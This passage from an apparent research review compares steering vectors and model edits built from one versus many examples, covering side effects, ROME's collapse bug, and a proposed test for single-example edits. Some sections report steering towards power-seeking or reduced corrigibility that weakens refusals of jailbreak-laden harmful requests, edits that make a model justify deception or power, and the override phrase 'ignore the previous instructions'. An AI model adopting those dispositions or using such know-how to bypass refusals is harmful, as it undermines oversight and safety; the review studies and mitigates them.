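He also compared the difference from each pair, which is the vector a user with only that pair would get, with the average of all 250 in its training set. For the six behaviours that responded best to steering, the individual differences agreed well with the average. For the six that responded worst, they scattered, and some were at right angles to it. A single pair is therefore more reliable for behaviours that are easy to steer, but a user can't tell from one pair which behaviours those are.

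A low cosine doesn't prove that a vector will fail, though. Braun also built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, for example with and without an explicit instruction. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so the calculation's assumption of a single correct direction may be wrong.

### One pair against many

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) compared small and large samples directly in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*. They steered two versions of Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion weights, towards or away from traits such as agreeableness, honesty and seeking power. Like Braun, they took their examples from Model-Written Evaluations, a public collection of multiple-choice questions written by a language model. Results improved with more examples but levelled off at around 80 to 100.

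Vectors made from small samples also lowered the models' scores much more on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The researchers averaged the change in score across behaviours and used the same strength setting for all the vectors.

| Examples behind the vector | Change in MMLU score, 8B model | Change in MMLU score, 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7% | −60.0% |
| 2 | −8.9% | −31.6% |
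| 3 | −4.8% | −17.3% |
| 5 | +3.2% | −9.0% |
| 34 | +3.4% | −8.4% |
| 89 | +3.7% | −8.4% |

The calculation predicts this because a vector from one pair carries the most unwanted material. Adding a few more examples removes most of the damage. Five pairs are not much harder to write than one, and using five would avoid nearly all the loss that more examples can prevent.

In the same results, the 70B model's MMLU score fell more than the 8B model's at every sample size. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that larger models resist this kind of damage better, which comes from a different test in which the 70B model's text stayed coherent at higher steering strengths.

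Hao and colleagues also tried ActAdd, which uses exactly one pair. Their pairs were short descriptions of opposite behaviours, such as maximising one's control over decisions and deferring to humans. The resulting vectors transferred poorly to the multiple-choice questions, although they did better on the 70B model than on the 8B one. The single pair was also a different kind of text from the test questions, which may also explain the poor transfer, so the MMLU results are better evidence about the number of examples.

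Using more examples did not make steering work in new situations. The researchers wrote 540 questions closer to what a user might ask, including open-ended ones such as whether leaders should centralise decisions in a crisis. A language model graded each reply for the target behaviour and for coherence, and the researchers multiplied the two grades. Neither the vectors from many pairs nor those from one pair made an obvious difference, but the one-pair vectors degraded the replies faster as their strength increased. The shop owner would face a similar problem if the example were about a late parcel and customers wrote about broken kettles.

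### Inputs that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of whether steering works consistently across inputs. Earlier studies had mostly reported averages. They tested two models, Llama 2 (7 billion weights) and Qwen 1.5 (14 billion), on 40 datasets, nearly all from Model-Written Evaluations. Most datasets had 1,000 questions, and the team used 40% of them to build the steering vector and 50% to test it.

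Each question has two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. The researchers took the model's logit for that answer (the score it turns into a probability) and subtracted its logit for the other answer. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is the steerability. A slope of 1 means that each unit of strength multiplies the odds of the answer that shows the behaviour by about 2.7, and a negative slope means that steering makes that answer less likely.

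Every behaviour had a wide range of slopes across inputs, including some negative ones. For several behaviours, nearly half of the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that the vector shifted the model's behaviour in the wrong direction. An average can hide this. If 55 inputs out of 100 have a slope of 2 and the other 45 have a slope of −1, the average is still positive, at 0.65.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues randomised whether the wanted answer was labelled A or B, so the vector should not have favoured either letter. But the models were easier to steer when the wanted answer was B for one behaviour, and when it was A for another. Many datasets also used "Yes" and "No" as answers, and steering was generally easier when the wanted answer was "Yes". These biases explained much of the variation for some behaviours and little for others.

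These vectors came from hundreds of pairs, so small-sample noise alone does not explain the anti-steerable inputs. A vector from one pair would have the same problem plus its own noise. The test is narrower than ordinary use because it measures a shift between two answer labels. Steering can shift the model slightly toward the unintended label without changing its answer, and it may affect a reply of several sentences differently from a single letter.

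Tan and colleagues then added prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well without these instructions mostly kept working, though less well on average, especially on Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly in both settings. This is a drawback because people mostly want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

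### Which behaviours respond to steering

Much the same behaviours were easy or hard to steer in both of that study's models, so the behaviour seems to matter more than the model. Braun's thesis offers a partial explanation. When the differences from individual pairs were closer in direction, the vector had a larger effect and fewer inputs were anti-steerable. Steering also worked better when the activations for wanted and unwanted answers formed two separate groups along the vector. Where the groups overlapped, no single direction captured the behaviour well. Both measures require a set of pairs, so a user with 50 examples could use them to check whether steering is likely to work, but a user with one example could not.

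Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, studied a wider range of behaviours and free-form replies. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 targets, using 200 examples for each, and had GPT-4.1 grade from 0 to 100 how strongly the replies showed the target. They also tried simply instructing the same model to play the part.

| Kind of behaviour | Example | Steering | Prompt |
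|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | Flattery | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona types | A pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a general disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to impersonate someone. This fits the results on public figures well. It also fits the shop owner's request, where the warmer tone is a disposition and the offer to trace a parcel is a specific thing to say. Formatting was less predictable. Steering could produce double spacing, but it often did worse than a prompt at producing capital letters.

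A reply with a high trait score wasn't necessarily useful. Across all trials, steered replies averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. Their coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 for the prompted models. If these averages include the strongest settings, which ruined the text, choosing the strength carefully would give higher scores. Still, relevance and coherence fell throughout as the strength increased, while the trait peaked at low to moderate settings and then faded.

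For a vegan persona, vectors from few examples worked best at low strengths, while vectors from many examples kept improving at higher ones. The raw difference between wanted and unwanted examples shrank as the number of examples grew, even though steering improved. Across the 50 behaviours, the size of that difference had almost no correlation with success (−0.045). This is compatible with Braun's findings, because he measured how consistent the differences were, not how large. In the calculation above, the vector from one pair is about three times as long as the one from 100 pairs, but much worse.

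*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that adding a vector to a whole block of activations is too crude, because some of the block's dimensions help and others do harm. On yes-or-no questions, Llama 2 answered 70.52% correctly without steering, 73.70% when an existing method steered whole blocks, and 74.53% when the researchers steered one dimension of a single block. They had tried 32 dimensions of that block, so some of this last gain could be luck. The results for their full method, AUSteer, are more convincing. It changes at most 100 dimensions and raised Llama 2's average accuracy on five reasoning and mathematics tasks from 56.01% to 61.34%, compared with 58.47% for CAA.

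AUSteer chooses dimensions by how consistently each one differs between good and bad answers. It can't do much with one pair, because every dimension that differs at all is then perfectly consistent. Its accuracy rose with the number of pairs, and 300 to 500 did about as well as 1,000. Hao and colleagues needed only 80 to 100, presumably because estimating one average direction takes less evidence than picking out individual dimensions.

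### Writing a prompt instead

Someone who can describe the behaviour they want may not need an example. The benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of controlling a model's output, using two sizes of Gemma 2. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders, which had attracted a lot of interest as a steering tool, were not competitive. Simple differences between average activations did well at a separate task, detecting whether a text contains a concept, so a direction can be good for recognising a concept without being the best way to produce it.

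Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the result for sparse autoencoders. By choosing and labelling features with a supervised procedure, they got close to the performance of LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. Users of EasyEdit2's demo can adjust such features without providing an example, and this work suggests that the features can work well if chosen carefully. It does not show that a beginner searching by name would choose the right ones, and it does not overturn the finding that prompting outperforms the other methods.

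EasyEdit2's results table appears to contradict AxBench, since CAA beat the automatic prompt on both goals and both models. Xu and colleagues say that the prompt's success depends heavily on its quality and on the task. The choice of models may also explain the result. The paper names the instruction-tuned version of Gemma for its selected cases but not for this table, and a prompt would be at a disadvantage if the table's models had not been trained to follow instructions. The paper's guidance to users cites AxBench and says that prompts often perform strongly with little setup.

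Steering has some advantages that these scores don't capture. Its strength is adjustable, it takes up no space in the prompt, and a customer can't override it just by writing "ignore the previous instructions". It isn't completely secure against users, though. Hao and colleagues found inputs that reversed a steered behaviour, but they needed an automated search to produce them and thought such text was unlikely to occur naturally.

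Based on this comparison, a prompt suits the shop owner better than a steering vector. "Apologise for delays and offer to trace the parcel" covers both parts of the request, and writing it doesn't require access to the model's activations. A steering vector would be more attractive if the model followed the instruction at first but later returned to its old manner.

### Cases where one example was enough

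The best result for one-example steering comes from models that describe images. These models often hallucinate objects that aren't in the picture. In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, Shi, Yang and Liu (2026) used a single example to reduce this in LLaVA-1.5, a model that processes both images and text. Steering cut the share of its captions that mentioned at least one absent object from 53.0% to 28.8%, while the share of real objects it mentioned fell only from 81.0% to 77.3%.

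Their method, OSGA, does much more with the example than subtract one activation from another. It first has the model answer several times about each image in a pool, then picks the image whose answers vary most in quality. The reasoning is that the model can answer correctly about such an image but doesn't do so reliably. One chosen image shows giraffes on a hillside. The model's better caption describes two giraffes, and its worse one adds an ostrich.

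The software then adjusts the vector step by step to make the good caption more probable and the bad one less probable. A second training term keeps the vector near a reference point, which is obtained by having another model redraw the image from the caption. Any error in the caption will also appear in the new picture, so the difference between the two pictures indicates the error.

Shi and colleagues tested how much the choice of example mattered by running the procedure on ten random ones. The table also includes a simpler test, apparently without the step-by-step training, that applied a vector from one random image to 500 others.

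| Vector | Captions with an invented object | Real objects mentioned | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 81.0% | 73.0 |
| From one random image, apparently untrained | 51.4% | 80.1% | not given |
| Trained on one random example | 24.6% | 67.4% | 74.4 |
| Trained on the selected example | 25.8% | 77.6% | 79.9 |

The simpler vector improved results by only 1.6 points, less than the variation between images. Most of the improvement came from training. The choice of example also mattered. With random examples, the model invented slightly fewer objects but left out many more real ones, so counting only invented objects would make the worse vector look better.

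The authors describe the procedure as self-supervised because the model writes both captions. But to choose the image, the software has to score captions for invented objects, which requires labels for what is in each picture. So although the vector comes from one example, someone has to supply a labelled pool and a way of scoring it. The method also improved the model's recognition of abusive memes, from 46.3% to 55.7% on average. Most of the gain came from memes in the "harmfulness" category, while accuracy on sarcasm hardly changed.

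OSGA builds on work by Dunefsky and Cohan, who reported in 2025 that vectors optimised on a single example could change safety-relevant behaviour in text models. These results are an exception to the claim in *COLD-Steer* (2026) that training a steering vector that works on new inputs takes many labelled examples. One example may be enough when the same correction applies to every image, as with the goal "don't mention what isn't there".

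In a second case, *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) steered robot-control models, which turn camera images and spoken-style commands into movements. COAST records the model's activations during successful and failed attempts at a task, normally 15 attempts in all. It then finds the directions in which activations vary during successes but not during failures, and weakens the others. In effect, it filters the activations, whereas a steering vector adds the same vector to all of them.

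A single successful attempt was enough to raise a real robot's success rate at closing a microwave door to 46%. The researchers ran 15 trials per task, so this is probably seven successes, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 75%. The attempt also provided more data than a pair of sentences would, because it produced many sets of activations as the robot moved. The method also needs failed attempts for contrast, and with the usual 15 attempts there would have been 14 failures.

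With the same recordings, plain CAA raised average success rates in simulated tasks by 0 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of tasks, compared with 11 to 33 for COAST's simplest version. Miao and colleagues found that about 1% of the dimensions separated success from failure, which is still more than the single direction a steering vector can follow. They also found that failures tended to be more alike across tasks than successes were. A filter built for one task sometimes improved another, more often when their failures overlapped. The failures may therefore have contributed more to the microwave result than the one success did.

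## Side effects on everything else the model does

A locality score covers very little of what a model does, because it is usually based on short answers to a few questions like the one about the clock tower. Some tests compare the probabilities of two fixed answers instead of having the model write one. They count a success if the old answer is still more likely than the one from the edit, so a model can pass even if it would no longer write either.

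*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes two edits to GPT-2 XL, both made with ROME through EasyEdit, for which the score is misleading.

| Edit | Locality | Perplexity | Score on PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker of Motion changes from Apple to Microsoft | 1 | 6,274.74 | 54.6% |
| Vanderbilt University moves from Nashville to Toronto | 0 | 68.38 | 70.8% |

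PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, so guessing scores about 50%. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. It is the exponential of the average of −log P(next piece), so a perplexity of 68 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 68 equally likely pieces. The first edit got a perfect locality score even though it wrecked the model, while the second got zero despite doing hardly any general damage.

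Yang and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity after each edit. In their tests on three models, edited models with higher perplexity also did worse on the other tasks, and as few as 50 sentences were enough to measure it. They intend the measurement to flag drastic changes, not to gauge ability precisely. A model that still writes fluently but now writes about the wrong things could pass this check.

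### Searching for changes nobody predicted

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline for finding side effects without deciding in advance what to look for. It gives the original and changed models the same prompts, grouped by topic, and collects short free-form replies. For each group, a strong language model reads 20 replies from each model and describes how the two models differ.

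The description might be wrong, so a second language model tests it on replies to prompts that the first was not given. It gets the description and one reply, without being told which model wrote the reply, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the reply fits the original model. These ratings are used to calculate an AUC, the chance that a random reply from the original model gets a higher rating than a random reply from the changed one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With N ratings, half for each model, chance moves the AUC by about 1/√(3N), or 0.04 for the 200 ratings used in the editing test. The pipeline keeps a description only if its AUC is too high to be explained by chance, after a correction for testing many descriptions.

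To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed one copy of a model to play one of 36 personas. The pipeline identified the persona in every run, even from prompts on other subjects. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, where there was little to detect, none of the 135 descriptions based on personality prompts passed.

The editing test used ROME to make ten successive edits to Llama 3 8B. A conventional test, which asks whether the model would agree with a statement and measures only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", showed an average shift of about 0.015. But the pipeline confirmed many differences in free text.

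| Prompts | Descriptions tested | Descriptions confirmed (average of three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about personality and values | 135 | 41.0 |
| Openings of Wikipedia sentences | 50 | 37.3 |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 15 | 12.7 |

The edited model kept writing about the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union. Given the opening of a sentence about an actor, it often described an exile, a political prisoner or the winner of a human-rights award. This is probably because one edit had made Tirana, Albania's capital, the place where the theatre director Abel Seyler died, and another had placed a death in Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic. The model also turned ordinary prompts into questionnaires with rating scales, perhaps because the edits were written as questions.

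Pope and colleagues also report that the edited model became more willing to justify deception or the pursuit of power. The evidence for this ethical drift is much weaker than for the political drift. The best description of the political drift had an AUC of 0.88, while the examples they print for the ethical drift have AUCs of about 0.58 to 0.60, so a judge who knew what to look for would do only slightly better than guessing.

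The locality score for these ten edits averaged 0.80, and five of the ten scored a perfect 1. A careful user could have inferred from the average that something had changed, but not that the model had started to write about Albania.

The pipeline finds only differences that its prompts bring out. The Harry Potter model looked unchanged on personality prompts but gave vaguer and less accurate completions of Wikipedia sentences. The pipeline can also miss rare failures, because the replies are a sample of typical behaviour. A confirmed description is useful as a whole for telling the models apart, but some of its clauses may be false. The number of confirmed descriptions also depends on the judge. The average per set of prompts fell from about 29 to 14 and 17 when two other language models were used as judges. Because the study tested one set of ten edits, it can't show how much effect a single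 edit would have had. An audit like this costs about ten cents per description in fees, or about $20 for all 200, plus the computing needed to produce the replies.

### The fault that let one edit break a model

The Motion edit was not an isolated case. Yang and colleagues found that certain single ROME edits left GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 unusable. After one edit to record that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, GPT-J could no longer write a coherent sentence, and its scores on three standard tasks fell almost to chance level.

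Two groups independently traced the collapse to a fault in ROME's code. The published formula uses one key throughout, k∗, averaged over random opening texts. As Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, show, the code used a second key in two places. This key, written k₀ here, comes from the plain prompt with nothing before it:

W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk₀).

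With k∗ in both places, the denominator is always positive. With two different keys it can be close to zero, which makes the change enormous. In the earlier toy case, W and C are the identity, k∗ = (1, 0) and v∗ = (0, 1). Suppose k₀ = (0.01, −1). The denominator is then 0.01, and the edit adds (−1, 200) times the first number of each key to that key's output. The edit prompt still gets exactly the right result, (0, 1). But the unrelated fact at (0.8, −0.6), which came out as (0, 0.2) under the correct formula, comes out as (0, 159.4). An edit can therefore pass its reliability test and still ruin almost all of the model's other outputs.

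*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measured this in real models. On GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for edits that caused a collapse. In almost all of the collapses on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single word at the very start of the prompt. The first piece of a text is processed with no earlier text to draw on, and its key is quite unlike the keys of later pieces. Llama 2 mostly avoids the problem because its software puts a special marker before every prompt. It collapsed on only 21 of 21,919 CounterFact entries, where the subjects ended in a full stop, for reasons still unexplained.

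The repair is to use the averaged key everywhere.

| Model | Perplexity before editing | Highest after a collapse-causing edit, original code | Highest after the same edits, corrected code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68.77 | 26,084.66 | 70.71 |
| GPT-J | 49.04 | 25,909.24 | 51.77 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.18 | 10,574.76 | 33.20 |

The corrected code prevents the collapse, but the edit itself often fails. On the same difficult entries, the code produced the new fact only 5% of the time on GPT-2 XL and 31% on GPT-J, because a question that opens with the subject's name still produces the odd key. Putting random text before the question raised both figures to 100%, but that is an unusual thing to require of users. Gupta and colleagues tried the opposite repair, using the plain key everywhere. This also prevented the collapse, but the edits carried over less well to rephrased prompts.

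Even the faulty code did little measurable harm for the great majority of facts. Among 1,000 randomly chosen ordinary edits, each made to a fresh copy of the model, the highest perplexity was 74.32 on GPT-2 XL and 36.68 on Llama 2.

### What one behaviour edit costs

DINM, the method that teaches refusals from one harmful request, changes far more than a single association. Wang and colleagues measured its side effects on two ordinary tasks, answering trivia questions and summarising news articles. They scored each news summary by its word overlap with a reference summary, and repeated both tests with parts of the method removed.

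| Version | Mistral-7B, questions | Mistral-7B, summaries | Llama 2, questions | Llama 2, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.24 | 16.43 | 55.15 | 22.29 |
| Full DINM | 47.53 | 13.01 | 53.37 | 20.22 |
| Tuning only, no fixed instruction | 50.63 | 17.61 | 54.27 | 21.90 |
| Fixed instruction only, no tuning | 40.82 | 13.25 | 52.26 | 20.98 |

Wang and colleagues call the loss relatively minor. That is fair for Llama 2 but not for Mistral, which lost a fifth of its summarisation score. An edited model asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court would typically apologise and say it has no opinions.

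The lower rows suggest that most of the decline comes from the instruction that DINM adds to every query, not from the changed weights. Without the instruction, the edited Mistral answered questions almost as well as the original and summarised slightly better. The instruction alone harmed question answering more than the full method did. Running the edited model without the instruction avoids most of the decline but also loses part of the protection.

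The damage also depends on the example. In a second test, Mistral's question score averaged 42.88 across three edits made from different examples, with a standard deviation of 4.63. Conventional safety training on the full dataset scored far lower, at 10.25 and 6.12 for the two methods tried. None of these scores measures the repetitive text that a safety grader can mistake for a success.

### Steering and refusals

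While a steering vector is active, it can affect behaviour unrelated to its purpose. The MMLU results already showed this for one-pair vectors, and vectors made from many pairs can also weaken refusals.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered three models for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness, then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests. Even the unsteered models sometimes complied, because most of the requests came with text meant to defeat refusals.

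| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary steering vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Vector without the known refusal direction | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Vector repaired with CAST | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The likely cause is superposition, which lets a vector for self-awareness also push along directions the model uses to refuse requests. Researchers had earlier identified one such direction and proposed removing it from the vector. The third row shows that removing it helps only a little, because refusals depend on more than one direction.

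CAST, the new method, learns a direction whose removal from the vector restores refusals of harmful requests. It constrains the search so that the vector keeps its intended effect and the model doesn't refuse more harmless requests. It then subtracts the part of the vector that lies along that direction.

The repaired vectors kept 105% of the original effect on the smaller Qwen model, 113% on Llama and 88% on the larger Qwen. The repair also worked against kinds of attack text not used in the search. False refusals hardly changed on everyday instructions, and on harmless questions that sound dangerous they rose to at most 3.2 percentage points above the unsteered level. Both limits were necessary. In one test on Llama, dropping them made the model also refuse about half of the harmless requests.

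Corrigibility and power-seeking have some connection to safety, so these results are weaker evidence about a vector for an unrelated trait such as politeness. The vectors also came from sets of contrasting pairs, so the experiment doesn't test whether a vector made from one pair would weaken refusals more. The repair needs a collection of harmful, harmless and on-topic prompts, which a user with one example won't have.

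### Damage that accumulates

Many weight edits do much more serious damage than one. Each edit changes the model's activations, and these changes add up. If 1,000 edits of equal size push the activations in unrelated directions, the total change is about 32 times that of one edit (√1,000), rising to 1,000 times if they all push in the same direction.

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) tested how long sequences of edits affect models' general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and reading. With most methods, fewer than 20 edits left Llama 2 7B largely unaffected. Beyond that, its performance fell quickly with some methods but held up for hundreds of edits with one called PMET. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters. Performance declined more slowly in models trained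 to follow instructions and, with ROME, in larger models.

Li and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that editing seriously weakens safety. They used one test of truthfulness and one of recognising toxic statements. Neither test measures refusals, and with many methods the scores rose after 100 edits.

Correcting ROME's code doesn't stop the gradual decline. When Gupta and colleagues gave each of 5,000 edits its own copy of GPT-J, similar subjects kept their old answers in 80.6% of comparisons. With all 5,000 edits in one model, this fell to 59.5%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. For the edited subjects, the new answers still scored higher than the old ones 97.9% of the time.

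Later work explains why the simple sum is too optimistic. According to *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's activations hardly vary along some directions, so even a small edit there is large compared with the normal signal. Repeated edits also shift these directions, making the model increasingly unstable. *KLOD* (2026) argues that each edit slightly redistributes output probability among words other than the target, which may eventually show up as a loss of locality.

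AlphaEdit delays the decline in general abilities. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) found that it withstood more edits than the methods it was compared with before those abilities collapsed. However, its protection is only approximate, and *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the small disturbances from successive edits accumulate. A newer method, *EngramEdit* (2026), does better by keeping edits out of the main weights. It changes only selected entries in a separate memory indexed by short word sequences, so it requires a model that has such a memory. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks, although its score on one of them, recognising paraphrases, fell noticeably more.

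Users of the older methods can still severely damage a model without noticing. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits with each of five combinations of model and method, mostly with published settings. Three combinations, including AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B and MEMIT on Mistral-7B, fell to about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four options. MEMIT on Qwen lost only about two points, from 62.75% to 60.50%. In all of these runs, edit success stayed at 100% and locality looked normal. Anand estimated the statistics for MEMIT and AlphaEdit from a fifth of the usual sample, which may have worsened the damage.

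A good MMLU score doesn't rule out damage either. Anand also ran a cautious form of fine-tuning that left Qwen's MMLU score unchanged after 1,000 edits. He then gave the model documents that agreed or conflicted with what it remembered about facts he hadn't edited. In the quarter of cases where each model was most confident about whether to rely on the document or its memory, the original model was wrong 21.7% of the time and the edited model 34.2%. Random changes of the same size to the weights had almost no such effect, so the cause was something specific to editing. Perplexity, which takes little compute to measure, had tripled from 9.80 to 28.96, so it would have revealed a problem that MMLU missed.

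The same weakness appeared when the model answered questions from retrieved documents. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1%, or to 45.4% with MEMIT's edits. The test was deliberately harsh, since every question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one.

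## A test that would show whether single-example edits are reliable

A convincing test would start from examples that users might really write, make an edit from each, and check how the model behaves in ordinary use. The studies described so far each do part of this. For example, a shop might want its support model to answer billing questions in two sentences. Its single example would be the question "Why is my bill higher this month?" with a two-sentence answer marked as preferred and a six-sentence answer marked as rejected.

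### Writing down the scope first

Developers should write down which replies an edit should change, and which should stay the same, before they make it. Otherwise it is too easy to call any unplanned change in other replies desirable generalisation. Facts about the world mostly determine which replies a factual edit should change, but someone has to decide this for an edit to behaviour.

Suppose a customer asks for an explanation of every line on an invoice. The shop might decide that a request for detail overrides the two-sentence rule. It might also decide that refunds count as billing and that help writing a complaint letter does not. Other decisions would be just as good, as long as the shop makes them before seeing any results. Two employees can then sort the same 100 customer messages by the written rule. If they disagree about 20 of them, the rule is too vague to test.

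### Many edits, drawn at random

The shop next collects 1,000 past billing questions and draws 100 at random, because a person picking the examples would tend to choose clear ones. Staff write a two-sentence answer and a longer one for each of the 100 questions. The software then makes 100 separate edits, each from one example and on a fresh copy of the model.

The number that counts is the number of edits. Testing one edit on 2,000 questions would show precisely how well that edit works, but almost nothing about the next one, which starts from a different example. If each edit produces *m* replies, then *N* replies in total carry about as much information as

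N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ measures how alike the results from one edit are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different edits, and 1 if every edit works either on all its prompts or on none. With 100 edits, 20 replies each and ρ = 0.5, the 2,000 replies are worth about 190.

A hundred billing examples support a claim only about billing. To test a general claim like the one in the EasyEdit2 abstract, researchers would also have to draw the behaviours at random from a list of changes that users have asked for.

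The team should choose the method, the layer, the strength and the number of training steps before it touches the 100 examples, because settings that suit one test can do badly on another. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) tuned one method for batches of 16 edits and found that this worsened its results on batches of other sizes. The test would be worth running twice, once with the toolkit's defaults and once with settings that an expert chose on separate examples, to show how much expert knowledge adds. It would not show whether a beginner can write a good example, which needs trials with people.

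### What to ask the edited model

The model should write its answers freely and stop by itself, since the QAEdit tests showed how much teacher forcing and cut-off answers can inflate a score. The choice of scoring can also change which method ranks first. Pohl and colleagues tested GPT-J on CounterFact, and MEMIT came first with 86.6% when they checked whether the new answer had become more probable than the old one. When the model had to write the answer, MEMIT scored 46.2% and fell behind two methods that put the fact in the prompt.

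Each edit then faces ten checks. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a shop that prints replies on receipts might want stricter ones.

| Check | Prompts per edit | Example | The edit passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1 | Why is my bill higher this month? | The reply has two sentences |
| Paraphrases | 10 | How come you charged me more than in May? | At least 9 replies have two sentences |
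| Other billing questions | 20 | Can I pay by bank transfer? | At least 18 have two sentences |
| Consequences | 10 | You charged me twice, so when do I get a refund, and how? | At least 9 have two sentences and cover both points |
| Longer conversations | 10 | A billing question after six messages about a broken kettle | At least 9 have two sentences, and the next reply about the kettle has its normal length |
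| Near misses | 20 | Bill from your repair team never turned up | At least 19 have their normal length |
| Requests for detail | 10 | Please explain every line of this invoice | At least 9 explain every line |
| Unrelated tasks | 20 | Summarise this warranty | At least 19 are as good as before |
| Correct content | All billing replies | Any of the billing questions above | At least 95% agree with the shop's records |
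| Broken text | All replies | Any of the prompts above | No reply is broken |

The team can test a rule about behaviour on cases that the rule covers but that don't resemble the example, such as a message with two questions. These cases are the nearest equivalent of a fact's consequences. The team also needs to define "normal length". It could have the unedited model answer the same prompt ten times and accept any length between the shortest and longest answers.

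Near misses matter especially here because the easiest way to pass the first three checks is to shorten everything. A steering vector with no rule for when to apply it will probably do that. Published results also suggest that brevity is easier to steer than an exact count. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that steering works most reliably on traits that affect a text's overall structure and style, and least reliably on unconventional or local traits. According to *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering often fails on complex formatting rules, such as starting every sentence with a vowel.

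### Checking the replies, and then the grader

A program can count sentences, but a crude one will treat the point in "£2.50" as the end of a sentence. It will also pass "Yes. Thanks." as a reply to a question about a refund, so the table has a separate check on content. Another program should look for endless repetition, as Dong and colleagues did with DINM, and people should read a sample of the replies it passes.

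Simple automatic grading can count wrong answers as correct. Pohl and colleagues examined a common method that looks for the expected words anywhere in the model's text. In one example, the prompt asked where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, and the expected answer was Rome. The model wrote about his years in parliament and then wrongly gave Rome as his birthplace, but the method counted this as correct. Such mistakes had more chances to occur in longer texts.

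High agreement between the grader and human readers is reassuring only if failures are common. When Dong and colleagues checked DINM on English requests, the automatic judge and the human annotators agreed on 96 of 100 replies, yet the judge labeled more than twice as many replies unsafe as the annotators did. An audit sample drawn at random from all replies may contain hardly any failures to check.

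The shop's auditors should therefore read, say, 100 replies that the grader passed and 100 that it failed, without knowing which method produced them. Even if they find no mistakes among the 100 passes, up to about 3% of all passes could still be wrong, because with a 3% error rate, a sample of 100 would contain no mistakes nearly 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048).

### Three comparisons

The unedited model should also answer every prompt. Pohl and colleagues found that unedited GPT-J scored 54.3% on RippleEdits when scored from free text, higher than with any of the four editing methods they tried. Some RippleEdits questions check that the model has kept its old knowledge, so an unedited model can do well on them. In the billing test, the unedited model might already answer a third of the questions in two sentences, and those answers shouldn't count as successes for the edit.

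The same comparison shows whether an edit sometimes makes things worse. Billing replies that get longer would be the equivalent of the anti-steerable inputs that Braun counted.

The second comparison is with a plain prompt, "Answer billing questions in two sentences." If it works as well as the edit, most shops have no reason to edit the model. For facts, the equivalent is to store the new information as text and add it to the prompt when it is relevant to a question. He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, built a simple version called SCR (Selective Contextual Reasoning), which beat the methods that change weights in all their tests.

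The third is an edit made from more examples. The team could repeat the test with 10 and 100 examples per edit, drawn from the same collection. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that about 10 examples were enough to capture a steering direction, while 100 or more reduced the noise and allowed stronger steering before the text became incoherent. If 10 examples do much better than one, the shop can spend another half hour writing them.

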